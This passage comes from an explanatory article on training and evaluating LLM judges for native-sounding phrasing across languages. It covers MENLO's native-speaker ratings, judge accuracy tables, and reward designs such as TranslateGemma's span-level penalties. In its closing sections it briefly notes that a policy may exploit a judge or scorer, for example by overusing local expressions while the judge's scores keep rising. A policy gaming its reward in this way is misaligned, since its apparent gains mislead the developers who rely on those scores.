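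An experiment could settle this without any training. A team could take pairs of answers that differ only in one literally translated phrase and have the judge score each answer with an English reference, with a reference in the target language, and with none. If the literal version gained points only when the reference was in English, the team could keep the reference for judging content and score style separately without it. The Swedish sentences and their English originals would be a good starting point. No one seems to have published such a test.

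### Native speakers rate answers in 47 varieties

A judge that must improve a policy's phrasing needs some idea of what native speakers like. Whitehouse and colleagues created MENLO to measure this and to train judges for it. They divided native-like quality into four dimensions. Fluency covers grammar, clarity and coherence compared with an expert native speaker. Tone covers the answer's voice and whether it is helpful and engaging. Localised tone covers local expressions and cultural sensitivity, as in a polite request for a second helping at a family gathering. Localised factuality covers whether the answer is correct and complete for the region, as in a question about preparations for a local holiday.

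Native speakers translated the English prompt templates and filled in local details. Models including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick wrote two answers to each prompt, and at least three native speakers of the variety rated each answer from 1 to 5 according to detailed guidelines. The researchers measured the raters' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

D_observed is how much the ratings of the same answer differ, and D_expected is how much they would differ by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The average alpha was 0.84, and alpha for fluency was 0.82. So with clear guidelines, native speakers can agree quite well on what sounds native.

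The researchers then had eight LLM judges grade the answers in the test set. They used the grades to work out which answer, if either, each judge preferred, and compared this with the human ratings. With three possible outcomes, random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Judge | Correct preferences, grading one answer at a time | Correct preferences, grading both together | After reinforcement learning, grading both together |
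|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 40.5% | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 42.2% | 59.1% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 50.5% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4% | 55.3% | – |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42.2% | 56.3% | 62.6% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 58.7% | – |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 58.0% | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 59.2% | – |

The gap between the untrained judges and native annotators is hard to express in one number, because alpha and the share of correct preferences are on different scales. But a judge that is right 40 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time, provides little guidance on phrasing. The Norwegian judges, which included Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, also graded one answer at a time, so some of their errors may come from giving both answers the same whole number when people saw a small difference. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

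The researchers trained Qwen3 4B and Llama 4 Scout on about 4,700 of the rated pairs. In reinforcement learning, the judge received one point for each grade that matched the human one, half a point for each grade one step off, and another point for the correct preference. This raised the share of correct preferences by 2.9 percentage points for Qwen and 6.4 for Llama. Training Qwen to imitate the grades without reasoning made it a worse judge.

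The trained Llama outperformed all the untrained judges, and according to the paper, it agreed with the human ratings about as well as annotators agreed with each other. Accuracy still varied greatly by language. The trained Qwen judge got 82.1 per cent of preferences right in Turkish but only 37.9 per cent in Bangladeshi Bengali. The differences did not simply follow the amount of text available in each language.

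When Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge on the English pairs alone, it did worse across the 47 varieties than before training. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, English preference data worked well for other languages, but those experiments concerned overall quality, much of which is content. A judge can learn what good advice looks like from English examples, but not how people in Dhaka would phrase it.

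### From judging to training

Whitehouse and colleagues then used their trained Qwen judge as a reward model to train another copy of Qwen3 4B, which wrote eight answers to each of 3,000 prompts. The judge graded the answers in pairs, and each answer's reward was its average grade. The researchers left out localised factuality because the judges were poor at assessing it. Native speakers of ten language varieties, including German, Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese, compared answers from before and after this training and could consider more than fluency.

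| Evaluator, same ten varieties | New policy better | New policy worse | Equal | Average before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 55.7% | 35.2% | 9.1% | 3.31 → 3.67 |
| Trained Llama 4 Scout judge | 69.7% | 9.6% | 20.7% | 3.36 → 4.22 |

Native speakers noticed an improvement. The judge and the policy started as the same model, so the judge had no better command of these languages than the policy, apart from what it had learned from the ratings. A reward model therefore doesn't need to write a language better than the policy does to improve the policy's writing, provided that it has been trained on native speakers' judgements.

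The Llama judge's ratings, however, showed more than twice as large a gain as the native speakers' ratings, and far fewer answers that had got worse. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that automated judges tend to favour a caricature of native style. A policy trained for longer with such a judge might use local expressions more often than anyone would. Native speakers would have to check for this periodically, because the judge's scores could keep rising even as it happened.

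The native speakers' figures combine fluency, tone and localised tone. The LLM judges found that tone improved most, by 1.04 points, compared with 0.89 for each of the other two. Native speakers may therefore have preferred the answers partly because they were friendlier or more helpful, rather than because the language was more natural. All ten varieties also have a relatively large amount of text available, so the experiment does not show that the method works for a language with little text.

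### Other rewards for natural language

A naturalness score for a whole answer still rewards or punishes every word in it equally. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a more precise method for translation models. The policy itself, prompted to act as the judge, marked the parts of a translation that did not sound like a native speaker's writing. It was told to overlook faults that came from an unnatural original. Training then lowered the advantage of only the marked words.

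If a good Norwegian answer had an advantage of +1.4 and the judge deducted 2 for "være for salg", the words in that phrase would have an advantage of −0.6 and the rest would keep +1.4. (The actual program also rescales the values.) Training would then make the good advice more probable and the literal phrase less probable.

After fine-tuning the models on translations by people and by Gemini, Google trained them with this reward and four others. Professional translators then marked errors in the output and weighted them by severity. For the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the error score fell from the original Gemma 3's 4.7 to 3.1 for English to Marathi, and from 5.2 to 4.2 for English to Swahili. It hardly changed for translations into German and rose from 11.6 to 13.4 for Japanese to English. The researchers attribute the rise to mistranslated names. The scores cover all kinds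 of errors, and Google reports no version trained without the naturalness reward, so its contribution is unknown. The judge and the policy were the same model, so the judge wrote each language as well as the policy did.

Other methods don't need a judge with opinions about style. *Do Large Language Models Have an English Accent?* measures naturalness by how closely the vocabulary and grammatical structures in a large set of model answers match those in human writing. Guo, Conia and colleagues then altered texts to create pairs of more and less natural answers and trained models on them with DPO, which improved both measures. The way they built the pairs determined which answer was preferred, so no model had to judge which sounded better. They worked on English, French and Chinese, which have far more native text to compare with than most languages.

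*Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) used an even simpler reward to make a model reason about mathematics in Swahili. A program counted how many character sequences the model's reasoning shared with a Swahili reference. A clever argument cannot mislead this reward, and it encourages the model to write in Swahili. But a translation program had written the reference, so reasoning that copied the program's phrasing would score higher than equally good reasoning in more natural words. The reward's design therefore makes it a biased measure of naturalness, although the researchers mainly wanted it to keep the model writing in Swahili.

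A team can also improve the text before training on it. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences* summarises work in which annotators marked unnatural passages in language models' translations, and researchers traced the problem to the models' training data. Asking for a natural style did not help consistently, but having a model revise its own translations did. In *Lost in Literalism* (2025), models trained on such polished translations wrote text with a lower perplexity, meaning that it was easier for a language model to predict. For English to German, perplexity fell from 56.5 to 40.0. Perplexity is an uncertain guide to naturalness, since the Swedish tests show that literal phrasing can also be quite predictable to models. A policy trained this way would also still imitate translations, though better ones.

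Samuel and colleagues used their fluency scorer only to measure fluency, but for languages with some native text and few human ratings, a team could also add such a scorer's output to the judge's reward. The scorer would assess phrasing, leaving the judge to assess content. Their scorer does not write, but it was built from NorMistral, which writes Norwegian well, and a scorer built from a weaker model might judge phrasing less accurately.

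A policy trained with a scorer could learn to exploit that scorer's weaknesses, and the scorer would then no longer be an independent test. Su and colleagues therefore evaluated their Thai policy with a different model from the one that had rewarded it.
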